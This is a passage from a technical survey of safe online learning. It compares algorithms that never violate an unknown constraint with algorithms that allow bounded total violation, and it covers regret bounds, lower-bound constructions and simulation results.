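The matching bounds of Zuo and Stradi cover finite sets of states and actions, so they do not settle the question for a learner that chooses a point from a general convex set, as in OSOCO, whose regret is about (d/s)√T.

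Part of the lower bound carries over. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, with loss 1 − x and the constraint ax ≤ ρ, where a is either ρ or ρ + 1/√T. The action x = 0 is safe and has margin ρ, so s = ρ. If a is the higher value, every feasible x is at least ε/(ε + ρ) below 1, which is the same 9 per cent as before. The readings are no more informative than in the example with two actions, so the rest of the proof is unchanged. This shows that the factor 1/s in OSOCO's bound is necessary when s = ρ, at least in one dimension.

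The problem is harder when the learner's known safe action has a much smaller margin than some other point in the set. A search like that of MA-OPS might reduce the leading term from √T/s to √T/ρ in this case too, since it relies on confidence widths adding up slowly, as they do for linear constraints. Zuo and Stradi do not prove this reduction. They point to *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025), which finds an action with nearly the largest margin under unknown linear constraints. Its method limits the total violation during the search but does not prevent it.

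### If only the final policy has to be safe

Some learners can experiment freely during training, and only the policy they deploy has to satisfy the constraint. An engineer might train a controller in a simulator, where violating the constraint harms nobody. The relevant measure is then sample complexity, the number of samples the learner needs to find a good policy.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies this problem when the learner can query a simulator about any state and action. According to Zuo and Stradi's summary, the number of samples grows like 1/ρ² if the final policy must satisfy the constraint exactly. The policies used to collect the data do not have to be feasible.

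The two-action example shows where the square comes from and how much relaxing the requirement helps. Suppose the zero-loss action appears to be exactly at the constraint limit, with an error bar of w, and the learner wants a final lottery whose loss is at most α above that of the best lottery.

- **Strict requirement.** The learner has to give the safe action a probability of about w/ρ, which costs about w/ρ in expected loss. To keep this below α, it needs an error bar of αρ, and therefore about 1/(αρ)² samples.
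- **Relaxed requirement.** If the final lottery may exceed the limit by up to α, the learner can simply choose the zero-loss action once w is at most α. That takes about 1/α² samples, whatever the margin.

With α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the strict requirement needs about a million samples and the relaxed one about 10,000.

These figures agree with the regret bounds. Regret of √T/ρ means an average loss of 1/(ρ√T) per round, which falls to α after 1/(αρ)² rounds, while regret of √T reaches the same average after 1/α² rounds. The 1/(sρ) term has no counterpart here because a learner that can experiment freely does not need a known safe action. A simulator can therefore remove the regret from exploring with a small starting margin, but the final policy must still satisfy a limit that the learner knows only approximately.

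## What can be had between zero and √T violation?

Some guarantees are weaker than per-round feasibility but stricter, in at least one respect, than a √T bound on total violation, and each involves a different tradeoff.

| Guarantee | Regret grows like | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant total violation (CV-OPS) | √T, times a factor that depends on ρ | Large violations during an initial search |
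| log²T violation beyond a tolerance ε (DOSLB) | log²T on well-separated problems | An excess of up to ε in every round |
| Feasibility in expectation (OSOCO) | (d/s)√T | Unsafe runs, if other runs are cautious enough |
| Constant signed violation, known constraint | √T | Violations that later slack cancels |

### Violating only during a search

CV-OPS (Constant Violation Optimistic Policy Search), the third algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, doesn't need to be given a safe policy or the value of ρ. It requires only that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. It first searches for such a policy and may violate the constraints during the search. It then runs S-OPS, which mixes optimistic policies with a safe baseline, using the policy it found as the baseline. With high probability, this second phase causes no violation.

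The search is a game between two learners. One chooses policies, and the other divides a total weight of 1 among the constraints. After each episode, the policy learner receives the weighted violation as a loss to minimize. The weight learner moves weight towards the constraints with the most accumulated violation to increase that loss. Neither learner uses the losses of the actual task.

The second learner matters when there are several constraints. Suppose action A is 0.3 below the first limit and 0.1 above the second, while action B is 0.1 above the first and 0.3 below the second. With fixed equal weights, the two actions score the same, and the policy learner might play A forever. The weight learner prevents this by putting more weight on the second constraint until the policy learner switches to B. Choosing A and B with equal probability is, on average, 0.1 below both limits, the largest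 margin available.

CV-OPS decides when to stop as follows:

1. After t episodes, it adds up the measured slack for each constraint, counting violations as negative. Let S be the smallest of these sums.
2. Both learners have low regret, so S is at least ρt − E. The error E covers their regret and the measurement noise, and grows like √(t log t).
3. The search stops when S reaches a threshold of at least 2E. This has to happen eventually because ρt grows faster than E.
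4. At that point E is at most S/2, so ρt is at most 1.5S, and the average slack S/t is at least two thirds of ρ. CV-OPS subtracts a further allowance for noise and is left with a guaranteed margin between ρ/2 and ρ.

The new baseline picks a policy at random from all those used in the search, drawing again each time S-OPS uses it. Its expected cost is the average cost over the search, so slack in some episodes can offset violations in others. If the learner alternated between A and B during the search, it would violate one constraint in every round, yet the resulting baseline would be safe.

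This relies on the convention of applying constraints to a lottery's expected cost. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) points out that if the cost of the drawn action were counted instead, even a learner that played the optimal lottery in every round would have linear violation.

Stradi and colleagues prove that the search lasts at most about 1/ρ⁴ episodes, regardless of T. Since an episode of L steps can add at most L to the violation, total violation is at most about L/ρ⁴. The fourth power comes from a loose step in the proof, which replaces √(t log t) with t^(3/4). Solving the original inequality instead gives about 1/ρ², up to a logarithmic factor. With ρ = 0.1, the tighter bound reduces the leading factor from 10,000 to 100.

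The constants are large, however. With one step per episode and δ = 0.05, the noise part of the stopping threshold is about 19.6√t. If ρ = 0.1, slack accumulates by at most 0.1 per round on average, so the search would take about 38,000 rounds even if both learners played perfectly from the start. The actual violation may be much smaller than the bound, because the proof assumes the maximum violation in every episode, while the policy learner improves during the search.

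Each episode of the search also adds at most L to the regret. After the search, the regret of CV-OPS grows like √T/ρ² when ρ is below 1, according to the original analysis of S-OPS. The sharper analysis by Zuo and Stradi should reduce this to √T/ρ, since it requires only a baseline with a guaranteed margin.

Their MA-OPS algorithm could also be adapted to search with less violation. MA-OPS looks for a policy with a large margin and mixes each candidate with a known safe policy. A learner without a safe policy could play the candidates directly. Each candidate's violation is at most the gap between its largest and smallest plausible margins, and these gaps add up to about 1/ρ over the search, so total violation would be at most about 1/ρ, ignoring the numbers of states, actions and steps. Zuo and Stradi do not analyse this variant, but their bound on the gaps does not depend on the mixing.

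Neither search removes the factor 1/ρ from the leading term of the regret, because the √T/ρ lower bound covers every learner whose total violation grows more slowly than √T. The two-action example behind that bound, with ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, shows how little a small allowance helps. A learner that may violate the constraint by a total of V in the problem where the better action is unsafe must have regret of at least about (100 − V)/0.11 in the other problem:

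| Allowed total violation | Forced regret |
|---|---|
| 0 | 909 |
| 10 | 818 |
| 50 | 455 |
| 100 | 0 |

The reduction in regret is proportional to the allowed violation divided by √T, so a constant allowance has a negligible effect on the √T/ρ term in long runs. It can still remove the need for a known safe policy, and with it the dependence on s.

### Ignoring excesses below a tolerance

A small excess may do no harm. Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of a drug's side effects on health is continuous, and that engineers often build wide safety factors into components. They therefore also measure violation beyond a tolerance ε:

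V_ε(T) = Σₜ max{ g(xₜ) − ε, 0 }

DOSLB, which is optimistic about both rewards and constraints, provably keeps this sum to at most order d² log²T / min(Δ, ε), where Δ is the separation between correct and wrong groups of constraints. With high probability, the bound holds for every ε at once.

As in the proof of DOSLB's regret bound, the reason is that the squared confidence widths add up only to about log²T. A round counts towards V_ε only if eₜ, the bound on its excess, is greater than ε. In that case the counted excess is at most eₜ, which is less than eₜ²/ε. Adding up these terms gives

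V_ε(T) ≤ (1/ε) Σₜ eₜ², which is about d² log²T / ε

This shorter argument doesn't involve Δ. Chen and colleagues handle rounds with wrong groups separately, which brings Δ into their bound, but the excess is at most eₜ in those rounds too. The violation bound therefore holds without their conditions on the optimum, and only the log²T regret bound requires a well-separated problem.

The bound worsens in proportion to 1/ε, and a smaller tolerance also takes longer to have an effect. In the running example, the optimistic learner's excess in round t is 1/√t after the first 16 rounds, so it drops below the tolerance after about 1/ε² rounds:

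| Tolerance ε | Round after which nothing counts | Total counted violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 96 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 996 |

With ε = 0.001, the counted violation after 10,000 rounds is still 186, compared with 196 when there is no tolerance.

The same result implies the ordinary √T bound. V_ε(T) omits at most ε of violation per round, so V(T) is at most V_ε(T) + εT. Choosing ε = d log T/√T makes both terms about d√T log T.

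For a fixed tolerance, the log²T bound is better only in long runs. With two dimensions and ε = 0.05, it becomes better after about 250,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The simulations by Chen and colleagues gave more favourable results. In their two-dimensional problem, with a limit of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.05, the average counted violation had almost stopped growing by round 5,000.

A tolerance is useful only if the system can absorb the excess, because DOSLB may exceed the nominal limit by up to ε in every round. If the limit is strict, the designer could give DOSLB a limit of b − ε instead, so that only excesses above ε violate the real limit. In the running example, lowering the limit from 0.25 to 0.20 leaves a total violation of about 17 over 10,000 rounds, but regret rises from −392 to about 600. The learner that scaled its actions back from the optimistic set had regret of about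 420 and no violation, although it needed a known safe action. A fixed reduction in the limit lowers reward in every round, whereas the scaling learner holds back less as its uncertainty shrinks.

### Feasibility in expectation

OSOCO can also keep the expected constraint value, averaged over all possible runs, within the limit in every round. It tightens each limit by s/T and sets δ low enough for this margin to cover the runs in which the error bars fail. If actions have length at most 1 and the constraint vector has length at most M, Hutchinson and colleagues set δ = s/(4MT). The error bars fail with probability at most 2δ, and the proof bounds each failure's contribution to the constraint value by 2M. Failures therefore raise the expected value by at most 4Mδ = s/T, the size of the margin.

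In the running example with s = 1/4, M = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the reserve is 0.000025 and at most one run in 80,000 fails.

The tightening itself adds very little regret. Multiplying the best feasible action by 1 − 1/T satisfies the tightened limit. If losses change by at most G per unit of distance, this adds at most G/T to the loss per round, or G over the whole run. The smaller δ has a larger effect, because it widens the error bars. With one dimension and noise of standard deviation 1, OSOCO's error bar at the end of the run is about 20 per cent wider than with δ = 0.05.

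The main term of the regret bound still contains 1/s. OSOCO therefore gains no speed from the change, and it becomes slightly more cautious.

On its own, though, the expectation requirement is weak. A learner could toss a coin before the first round, then stay 0.1 above the limit throughout if it lands heads and 0.1 below if it lands tails. This learner would comply, yet its total violation would be 0.1T in half of all runs. OSOCO avoids this because it also satisfies the constraint with high probability.

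The difference matters more when the constraint changes at random from round to round. OSOCO's guarantee then covers the average constraint, so an action can still violate the constraint drawn in a given round. Earlier algorithms for such problems have weaker guarantees for individual rounds, since they bound only the expected signed violation over the whole run, at about √T. However, they handle general convex constraints and don't need a known safe action.

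### Cancelling violations with later slack

Work on signed violation began with a known constraint, in *Trading Regret for Efficiency* by Mahdavi, Jin and Yang. A learner that knows the constraint can stay feasible in every round by projecting its actions onto the feasible set, and its regret is still of order √T. The projection can require a lot of computation, so they replaced it with a penalty for violating the constraint. The learner therefore violates the constraint at times to save computation, even though it already knows where the limit lies.

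The basic algorithm has regret of order √T and signed violation of order T^(3/4). A modified version reduces the signed violation to zero by tightening the constraint from g(x) ≤ 0 to g(x) ≤ −γ, with γ of order T^(−1/4). The learner may still exceed the tightened limit by a total of about T^(3/4), but the γ of slack per round adds up to γT = T^(3/4), which cancels this excess. The best action under the tightened constraint is worse by about γ per round, so regret also rises to order T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, regret is 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

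Yu and Neely (2020) later achieved regret of order √T with constant signed violation, assuming that ρ is positive. Their algorithm weights the penalty by a multiplier that rises after violations and can fall when the learner leaves slack. The signed violation can't exceed the final multiplier divided by its step size. When the multiplier is large, the penalty favors actions with enough slack to bring it down again. If the signed violation is at most C, tightening the constraint by C/T would reduce it to zero and add only a constant to the regret.

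For constraints that change at random, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) proves expected regret of order √T and expected cumulative violation of order √T log T without assuming that ρ is positive.

Similar guarantees exist for linear bandits with unknown constraints. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu and co-authors showed in 2021 that a learner that knows a lower bound on the largest margin can keep its running signed total at or below zero from some round onward.

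Hutchinson and colleagues argue that methods for known constraints do not solve the problem of never violating an unknown one, because these methods let the learner choose infeasible actions and use the constraint's exact value and gradient at each action. OSOCO receives only a noisy value.

The second problem would remain even with perfect information, because a signed total can return to zero after large early violations if later policies are very safe. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) uses total violation to rule out this kind of offsetting.

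## When does either guarantee become impossible?

The algorithms that never violate the constraint start from a known action that satisfies it with some margin. Without such an action, a learner that must never violate the constraint can have regret proportional to T, so its average shortfall never shrinks. Most bounds on total violation assume that the constraint stays the same throughout. If it changes from round to round, even a learner that may violate it can have regret or total violation proportional to T.

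### A safe action exactly at the limit

Knowing a safe action makes per-round feasibility possible, but it may not be enough for learning. Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, prove that, in general, any learner that satisfies the constraint in every round with high probability has linear regret. They study decisions arranged in a tree, where the learner moves at some points and chance at others, as in a card game. In their slides, Bernasconi and colleagues link the result to the margin of the strategy that the learner knows to be feasible:

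| Known feasible strategy | Regret without violation | Regret and total violation if violation is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly at the limit | T | √T |
| Margin s | √T/s | √T |

Zuo and Stradi's MA-OPS, which later improved on √T/s, also needs s to be positive.

The impossibility holds even in simple multi-armed bandits, as Stradi and colleagues point out. Suppose a hospital's standard treatment has an expected cost of 0.5, exactly the limit, and a loss of 1 per round. A new treatment has no loss, but its expected cost is either 0.4 or 0.6. The argument takes four steps:

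1. A lottery that gives the new treatment probability p has an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.1p if the new treatment is unsafe. Any positive p then violates the constraint.
2. A learner that is safe with probability 1 − δ must therefore, with at least that probability, never try the new treatment when it is unsafe.
3. The standard treatment produces the same readings whether the new one is safe or not. Until the learner tries the new treatment, it has no way to tell the two cases apart and behaves the same in both.
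4. So if the new treatment is safe, the learner still never tries it with probability at least 1 − δ. Its regret in those runs is T.

With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at least 9,500. The earlier formulas are consistent with this. The rule for mixing in a safe policy guarantees a candidate probability of only s/(s + 2w̃), which is zero when s = 0, and the regret term 1/(sρ) grows without limit as s approaches zero.

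An optimistic learner tries the new treatment. If each patient either has the side effect or doesn't, about 65 patients are enough to tell a side-effect rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6 with a 5 per cent error rate. If the treatment is unsafe, those trials add 6.5 to the total violation.

### Safe actions that reveal nothing

In the hospital example, the learner can find out about the new treatment only by using it. But when actions share an unknown parameter, the learner can learn about the others from a safe action, even one with no margin. In the running example, x = 1/4 has a guaranteed margin of zero, but readings there still let the learner rule out high values of a and then increase x.

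Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which a learner that must never violate the constraint cannot learn anything about it. The constraint is f·x ≤ 0, where f can be any vector of length at most 1, and the learner knows only that x = 0 is safe. Every other action is unsafe for some f, so the learner has to start at zero. The constraint value there is zero whatever f is, so the learner observes only noise and has to stay at zero in every later round.

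In one dimension, suppose the learner chooses x between 0 and 1 and earns x, and the true f is −1/2. Every action is then feasible and the best is x = 1, so a learner stuck at x = 0 has regret T. An optimistic learner plays x = 1 from the start and has no regret. If f were 1/2 instead, the optimistic learner would exceed the limit until its readings ruled out every f of zero or less, and would then switch to x = 0.

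### The eluder dimension and optimistic play

These examples don't settle to what extent optimism works for nonlinear constraints. For linear constraints, the learner's uncertainty cannot stay large, by the elliptical potential argument. For general constraints, Sridharan and Yoo use the eluder dimension, which measures how many actions in a row can have results that the learner could not predict from everything it had already tried.

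Let F be the set of possible constraint functions. An action is ε-dependent on earlier actions if any two functions in F whose squared differences over the earlier actions sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε on the new action. Otherwise, it is ε-independent. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is ε′-independent of its predecessors, for some single ε′ above ε.

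Suppose exactly one of ten drugs is unsafe. A learner that tests the drugs in turn can learn something new at most nine times, because the first nine results determine the tenth, so the eluder dimension is nine. In general, the eluder dimension is at most one less than the number of functions in F. For linear functions in d dimensions, it is about d log(1/ε), even though there are infinitely many such functions.

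The eluder dimension at the relevant scale, E, limits the sum of the learner's uncertainties. Let Q be a bound on the total squared error of the learner's predictions of the constraint.

1. The learner keeps every function in F that is close enough to its past predictions. Over all past actions, the squared differences between any two of these functions add up to at most 4Q.
2. Define the width at an action as the largest difference between two remaining functions there. If the width exceeds ε, then each separate group of past actions on which the new action depends accounts for more than ε² of the 4Q. There can be at most 4Q/ε² such groups.
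3. If k rounds have a width above ε, a counting argument shows that one of their actions depends on at least about k/E separate groups. Therefore k is at most about 4QE/ε², plus E.
4. Rounds with a width of at most α add at most αT to the sum of the widths. Adding up the other rounds, grouped by size, gives at most 20QE/α. Choosing α to balance the two amounts gives a total of order √(QET).

An action in the optimistic set exceeds the limit by at most its width, so the same total bounds the violation of optimistic play. Sridharan and Yoo state this bound for signed violation, but it also holds for total violation because widths are never negative. For linear constraints, Q and E are both about d up to logarithmic factors, which gives d√T again. Optimistic play has the same regret as the inner algorithm that chooses from the optimistic sets.

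### A safe set that cannot grow

Per-round feasibility needs a further condition, because the learner must be able to replace each optimistic proposal with a safe action that is either nearly as good or informative. Sridharan and Yoo measure this with

complexity = (extra loss of the safe action) − κ × (width at the safe action)

The extra loss is relative to the optimistic proposal, under the worst possible loss function. κ sets how much lost reward a unit of information justifies. If the complexity is zero or less in every round, the information always justifies the loss, and caution adds at most κ times the sum of the widths to the regret.

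In the running example, suppose a could be anything from 0 to 1. The first proposal is x = 1 and the largest certainly safe action is x = 1/4, so the extra loss is 3/4. The width at x = 1/4 is 1/4. With κ = 4, the complexity is 3/4 − 4 × 1/4 = −1/4, and the same κ keeps it at or below zero in every later round. In the problem where only the origin is safe, playing x = 0 instead of x = 1 adds a loss of 1 and the width is zero, so the complexity is 1 for every κ.

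Sridharan and Yoo prove that if the average complexity stays positive in the long run for some κ, whatever rule the learner uses to choose safe actions, then regret is linear. Their proof shows that the learner gets trapped in a set of safe actions with these properties:

- The learner can estimate the constraint value of every action in the set as precisely as it likes.
- For every action outside the set, some function in F matches all of those values and makes the action unsafe.
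- Every action in the set loses at least some fixed amount c more per round than the best safe action.

Even if the learner knew the exact constraint value of every action in this set, it could not certify that any action outside it is safe. It would have to stay in the set, and its regret would be at least cT.

The theorem covers problems with a single fixed loss function, a finite eluder dimension at every scale, and unsafe actions that are exactly as good as the best safe one. The learner may know the loss function. Under these conditions, a learner that chooses the action with the lowest loss in the optimistic set has no regret and a total violation of about √(QET). When Q and E grow only logarithmically, never violating the constraint therefore raises regret to order T, while allowing violation keeps both regret and total violation near √T.

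The result is asymptotic, so it does not show how soon the regret becomes large. The proof also assumes that a learner may play only actions that are safe under every remaining function, which is stricter than requiring safety with probability 1 − δ. Suppose a known safe drug has a loss of 1 and a thousand untested drugs have no loss, exactly one of which is unsafe. No untested drug is certain to be safe, so the safe set cannot grow. Yet a learner that picks an untested drug at random and uses it for ever has no regret and is safe in 99.9 per cent of runs. Picking at random would not work in the hospital example or the one-dimensional example at the origin, because one possible constraint makes every alternative unsafe.

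For finitely many actions, Sridharan and Yoo also show that safe actions are informative enough if every pair of functions in F differs by at least some Δ₀ on at least one action known to be safe. The learner can then play the most informative safe actions until only one function remains, and κ = 1/Δ₀ suffices.

For example, a hospital may have two theories about side effects. One predicts them in 30 per cent of patients on the standard drug and the other in 35 per cent. Telling the theories apart with a 5 per cent error rate takes about 950 patients. If the theories also determine which other drugs are safe, the hospital can switch to the best safe one. The method works even if the standard drug has no margin.

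### Constraints that change from round to round

Allowing violation removes the need for a safe action, but it does not help when the constraint depends on an opponent's future choices. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) demonstrates this with a small game. In each round the learner chooses a bold or a cautious action, and an opponent makes conditions calm or harsh. Each pair in the table lists the learner's reward and then the constraint value, which should average at most zero.

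| | Calm | Harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1, −1 | 1, +1 |
| Cautious | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

The benchmark is the best fixed lottery in hindsight whose average constraint value over the run is at most zero. If half the rounds are harsh, always being bold satisfies this requirement and earns 1 per round.

For total violation, one fixed sequence of conditions is enough to prove impossibility. Let the first half of the rounds be harsh and the second half calm, and suppose the learner is bold in a share u of the harsh rounds. Its total violation is uT/2. It earns at most uT, while the benchmark earns T. Therefore

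R(T) + 2V(T) ≥ T

Over 10,000 rounds, either regret or total violation is at least 3,333. The benchmark has a total violation of 5,000, so a learner that avoids violations is unlikely to match it.

Mannor and co-authors prove the stronger result that the goal is impossible even when violations can cancel. Their opponent keeps conditions harsh until the learner has been bold in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. It then keeps them calm for as many rounds as the harsh stretch lasted, and repeats the cycle. If the learner's share of bold actions never falls to three quarters, conditions stay harsh and the average constraint value remains above 1/2. If it does, the learner has been cautious in at least an eighth of all rounds by the end of the cycle. Half of the rounds were harsh, so the benchmark earns 1 per round and the learner at most 7/8.

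The learner in this game sees every past reward and constraint value exactly. It still fails because playing boldly in harsh rounds is acceptable only if enough calm rounds follow, and the opponent decides later whether they do. The best average reward the learner can guarantee is 1 minus the share of harsh rounds. If half of the rounds are harsh, it can guarantee only 1/2 instead of 1.

### Easier benchmarks and exact feedback

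Later work weakens the benchmark or limits how much the constraint can change. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) requires the benchmark to meet its budget over shorter windows, so a calm period far in the future cannot offset earlier overspending.

Other algorithms compete with only a fraction of the best reward. If some lottery satisfies the constraint with margin ρ in every round, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* gives this fraction as ρ/(1 + ρ), which is about 9 per cent when ρ = 0.1. Playing the benchmark's lottery with probability ρ/(1 + ρ) and the lottery with margin ρ otherwise satisfies the constraint in every round, because constraint values are at most 1.

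The same paper (2026) gives bounds that depend on how much the constraint changes. Let C be the total distance, over all T rounds, between the mean constraint values and a fixed reference. If the learner sees the losses and constraint values of all actions after each round, the bounds on regret and total violation are both about √T + C. If it sees only the constraint value of the action it took, the violation bound stays at about √T + C, but the regret bound rises to about √T + C√T. For 10,000 rounds and C = 20, the regret bound is 120 in the first case and 2,100 in the second, ignoring constants.

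Another solution is to require the benchmark to be feasible in every round. In the bold-or-cautious game, the benchmark can then play the bold action with probability at most 1/2, because a higher probability could violate the constraint in a harsh round. If half of the rounds are harsh, it earns 1/4 per round instead of 1.

With this benchmark, constraints can change arbitrarily, provided the learner sees the exact constraint function after each action. Aggarwal reports that in 2022, Guo and co-authors achieved regret of order √T with total violation of order T^(3/4). In 2024, Sinha and Vaze reduced the violation to √T log T by using a penalty that grows exponentially with past violation. In 2026, Sarkar and Sinha removed the logarithm for a fixed number of dimensions by projecting onto the set of actions that satisfy every constraint seen so far.

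A one-dimensional case shows why this projection works. Suppose the constraint in round t is x ≤ cₜ, with x and cₜ between 0 and 1, and the learner never plays above the lowest limit it has seen. It can violate the constraint only when a new limit is lower than all earlier ones, and then by at most the drop from the old lowest limit to the new one. These drops add up to at most 1, so the total violation is at most 1 however long the run is. The benchmark is within every limit, so the learner can always play it.

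### Two worlds with the same readings

This method depends on recognising each new limit. If the readings are noisy, a high constraint value may mean that the limit has dropped or that the measurement was wrong. Aggarwal turns this ambiguity into a linear lower bound, using two worlds in which the learner earns x for an action x between 0 and 1:

- In the first world, the constraint is always x ≤ 1/2. Each reading of the constraint value is wrong by +1/4 or −1/4, with equal probability.
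- In the second world, the readings are exact, but the limit itself is 1/4 or 3/4 in each round, with equal probability.

In both worlds, the learner observes x − 1/2 plus or minus 1/4, depending on a fair coin, so its actions have the same distribution in both, however much data it collects. It should play 1/2 in the first world, but only actions up to 1/4 are safe in every round of the second.

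If the learner always plays some x between 1/4 and 1/2, its regret in the first world is (1/2 − x)T. In the second world, it exceeds the limit by x − 1/4 in half of the rounds on average, so its expected total violation is (x − 1/4)T/2. The table shows the results for 10,000 rounds.

| Action | Regret in the first world | Total violation in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 1,250 | 625 |
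| 0.50 | 0 | 1,250 |

Regret plus twice the violation is 2,500 in every row. Aggarwal proves that no learner can make this sum smaller, even by varying its actions or playing outside this range. So either the regret in the first world or the violation in the second is at least T/12, or 833. For noise of standard deviation σ, the general bound is at least min(σ, 1)T/6.

The proof relies on the learner not knowing what kind of noise to expect. If the learner knows that the noise is normal with a given variance, it can eventually detect random changes in the limit, because they affect the shape of the distribution of readings. But which actions are always safe depends on the lowest limit that can occur, which normal noise makes hard to estimate. Aggarwal constructs two distributions of limits with different lowest values but the same mean, variance and many higher moments, so their noisy readings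 have almost the same distribution.

The resulting lower bound on the larger of regret and total violation is of order T(log log T / log T)² for fixed σ. Ignoring constants, that is about 5.8 per cent of T after 10,000 rounds and 1.4 per cent after a trillion. The average per round may go to zero, but very slowly. In the worst case, no algorithm can keep both regret and total violation below T^0.99, or below T raised to any other fixed exponent less than 1.

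### Overspending within an interval

Noise is less of a problem when slack in some rounds can offset violations in others, because the measurement errors also partly cancel. Over T rounds they typically add up to about σ√T. They would not cancel if only the positive parts of the readings were counted. For an action exactly at the limit, normal noise makes the average positive part about 0.4σ, which would add up to about 4,000σ of apparent violation over 10,000 rounds.

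Aggarwal's algorithm LEDGER uses signed readings to control budget violation, the largest overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. It keeps a running balance of the measured overspend and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, so earlier underspending cannot offset a later overspend. The constraint's weight in the next gradient step grows exponentially with this balance. The learner needs noisy estimates of the slopes of the loss and constraint, as well as the constraint value, but it does not need a safe action with a margin.

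Over T rounds, LEDGER has expected regret of order √T against the best action that is feasible in every round, and expected budget violation of order √(T log T). The constants are large. If the action set has width 1, the bound on the slope estimates is 1 and σ = 1, the upper bound on expected violation is about 130,000 after a million rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it exceeds 10,000, the largest violation possible in that time.

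A proof with a fixed constraint shows that the logarithm is unavoidable. In one problem the constraint value is c(x − 1), so every x between 0 and 1 is feasible. In the other it is cx, so only x = 0 is feasible. The readings differ by the constant c, which the proof makes small enough that noise obscures the difference. With σ = 1, any learner that keeps its expected budget violation below √T on all such problems has regret of at least (T/4)e⁻⁴ on some of them. This bound is about 46 after 10,000 rounds but about 4,600 after a million, when √T is 1,000. Total violation is never less than budget violation, so optimistic play also cannot avoid every logarithm in its bounds.

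### Why a fixed constraint avoids the linear bound

If the constraint is fixed, Aggarwal's second world is impossible. Any variation between readings at the same action must be measurement noise. This noise averages out as the learner repeats the action, so the confidence width shrinks and optimistic play has a total violation of about √T.

The same is true if the constraint varies at random but only its mean has to stay within the limit. Both worlds then pose the same problem, because x = 1/2 satisfies the mean constraint in each. A hospital cannot tell from such readings alone which requirement is appropriate, because instrument error and real differences between patients can produce the same scatter.

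Zero violation can be impossible even when the constraint is fixed. In Aggarwal's pair of fixed constraints, even if the learner knows that x = 0 is safe, that action has no margin under the second constraint. OSOCO shows that a known safe action with a positive margin removes this obstacle for linear constraints, because the learner can take small steps from it in any direction and measure the result without risk.

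A learner can avoid all violations even if the constraint changes somewhat, provided the feedback is good enough. Aggarwal reports that Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) achieve this for constraints that change by a bounded amount between rounds. Their learner starts from a known feasible action and sees the exact constraint after each action, and the constraint must leave some margin in every round.

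## When is the stricter guarantee worth the slower learning?

If the constraint stays fixed and the learner knows a safe action with some margin, a designer can choose either guarantee. The choice depends on how much performance the learner loses in practice by satisfying the constraint in every round, and on how much harm the violations would do.

### Measured differences

Three papers report simulations relevant to how much regret the stricter guarantee adds. Two tested DOSLB and OSOCO. The third, *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* by Gangrade and Saligrama, tested a strict algorithm, S-COLTS, and a permissive one, R-COLTS. Both randomly perturb their estimates and find the best action for the perturbed problem. R-COLTS plays that action, while S-COLTS first scales it back towards a known safe one, as OSOCO does.

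| Source | Problem | Strict methods | Permissive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2 dimensions, 1 unknown constraint, 10,000 rounds, 30 runs | Safe-LTS: regret over 7,000, no violation | DOSLB: regret below zero, violation about 800 |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | 2 dimensions, 1 unknown constraint, 30 runs | OSOCO: second-lowest regret, no violation | Drift-plus-penalty: lowest regret, sizeable violation |
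| Gangrade and Saligrama | 9 dimensions, 9 unknown constraints, 50,000 rounds, 100 runs | S-COLTS: regret slightly below that of Safe-LTS, no violation | R-COLTS: median regret about 600, violation about 3,300 |

All three problems are synthetic. Gangrade and Saligrama took their constraint coefficients from a published matrix, but they chose the rewards, limits and noise themselves. Only the other two papers compare strict and permissive methods directly.

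In the test by Chen and colleagues, the noise had variance 0.1 and Safe-LTS started with a known safe action that had a margin of 1/2. DOSLB exceeded the limit of 0.5 by an average of 0.08 per round, or 16 per cent. Safe-LTS lost 0.7 units of reward per round out of a possible 2, so it gave up nearly 9 units of reward for each unit of violation avoided. This is a high estimate for strict methods in general, because Safe-LTS was still choosing actions far inside the limit at the end of the run. Chen and colleagues also set DOSLB's failure probability to 0.000025, which widens its error bars and lets it go further beyond the limit.

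Hutchinson and colleagues used a problem in which violating the constraint gains little. The loss is three times the squared distance to a random target. The average target is 0.2 beyond the limit of 0.8, so the constraint affects the best choice. But always aiming at the average target, ignoring the constraint, would reduce the loss by only 0.06 per round compared with the best feasible action. Drift-plus-penalty still had lower regret than OSOCO, but its regret rose above OSOCO's when the weight it gives to losses was cut to a hundredth to keep violations small. The comparison is not entirely even, because the theory of drift-plus-penalty assumes that the learner sees the whole constraint function after each round, while OSOCO needs only one noisy value.

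Gangrade and Saligrama ran R-COLTS in its simplest form, with a single perturbation per round. Its regret of 600 is about 0.012 per round, where no action can earn more than 1. They describe its violation as about half of a theoretical scale of 6,600, which would make it about 0.066 per round, a quarter of the limit of 0.27. When they perturbed the reward and each constraint independently, instead of using one shared perturbation, regret roughly tripled and violation fell by a factor of about 1.5. On these figures, the change added about 1,200 units of regret and removed about 1,100 units of violation. A designer who only wants less violation may therefore have options that add less regret than a fully strict algorithm would.

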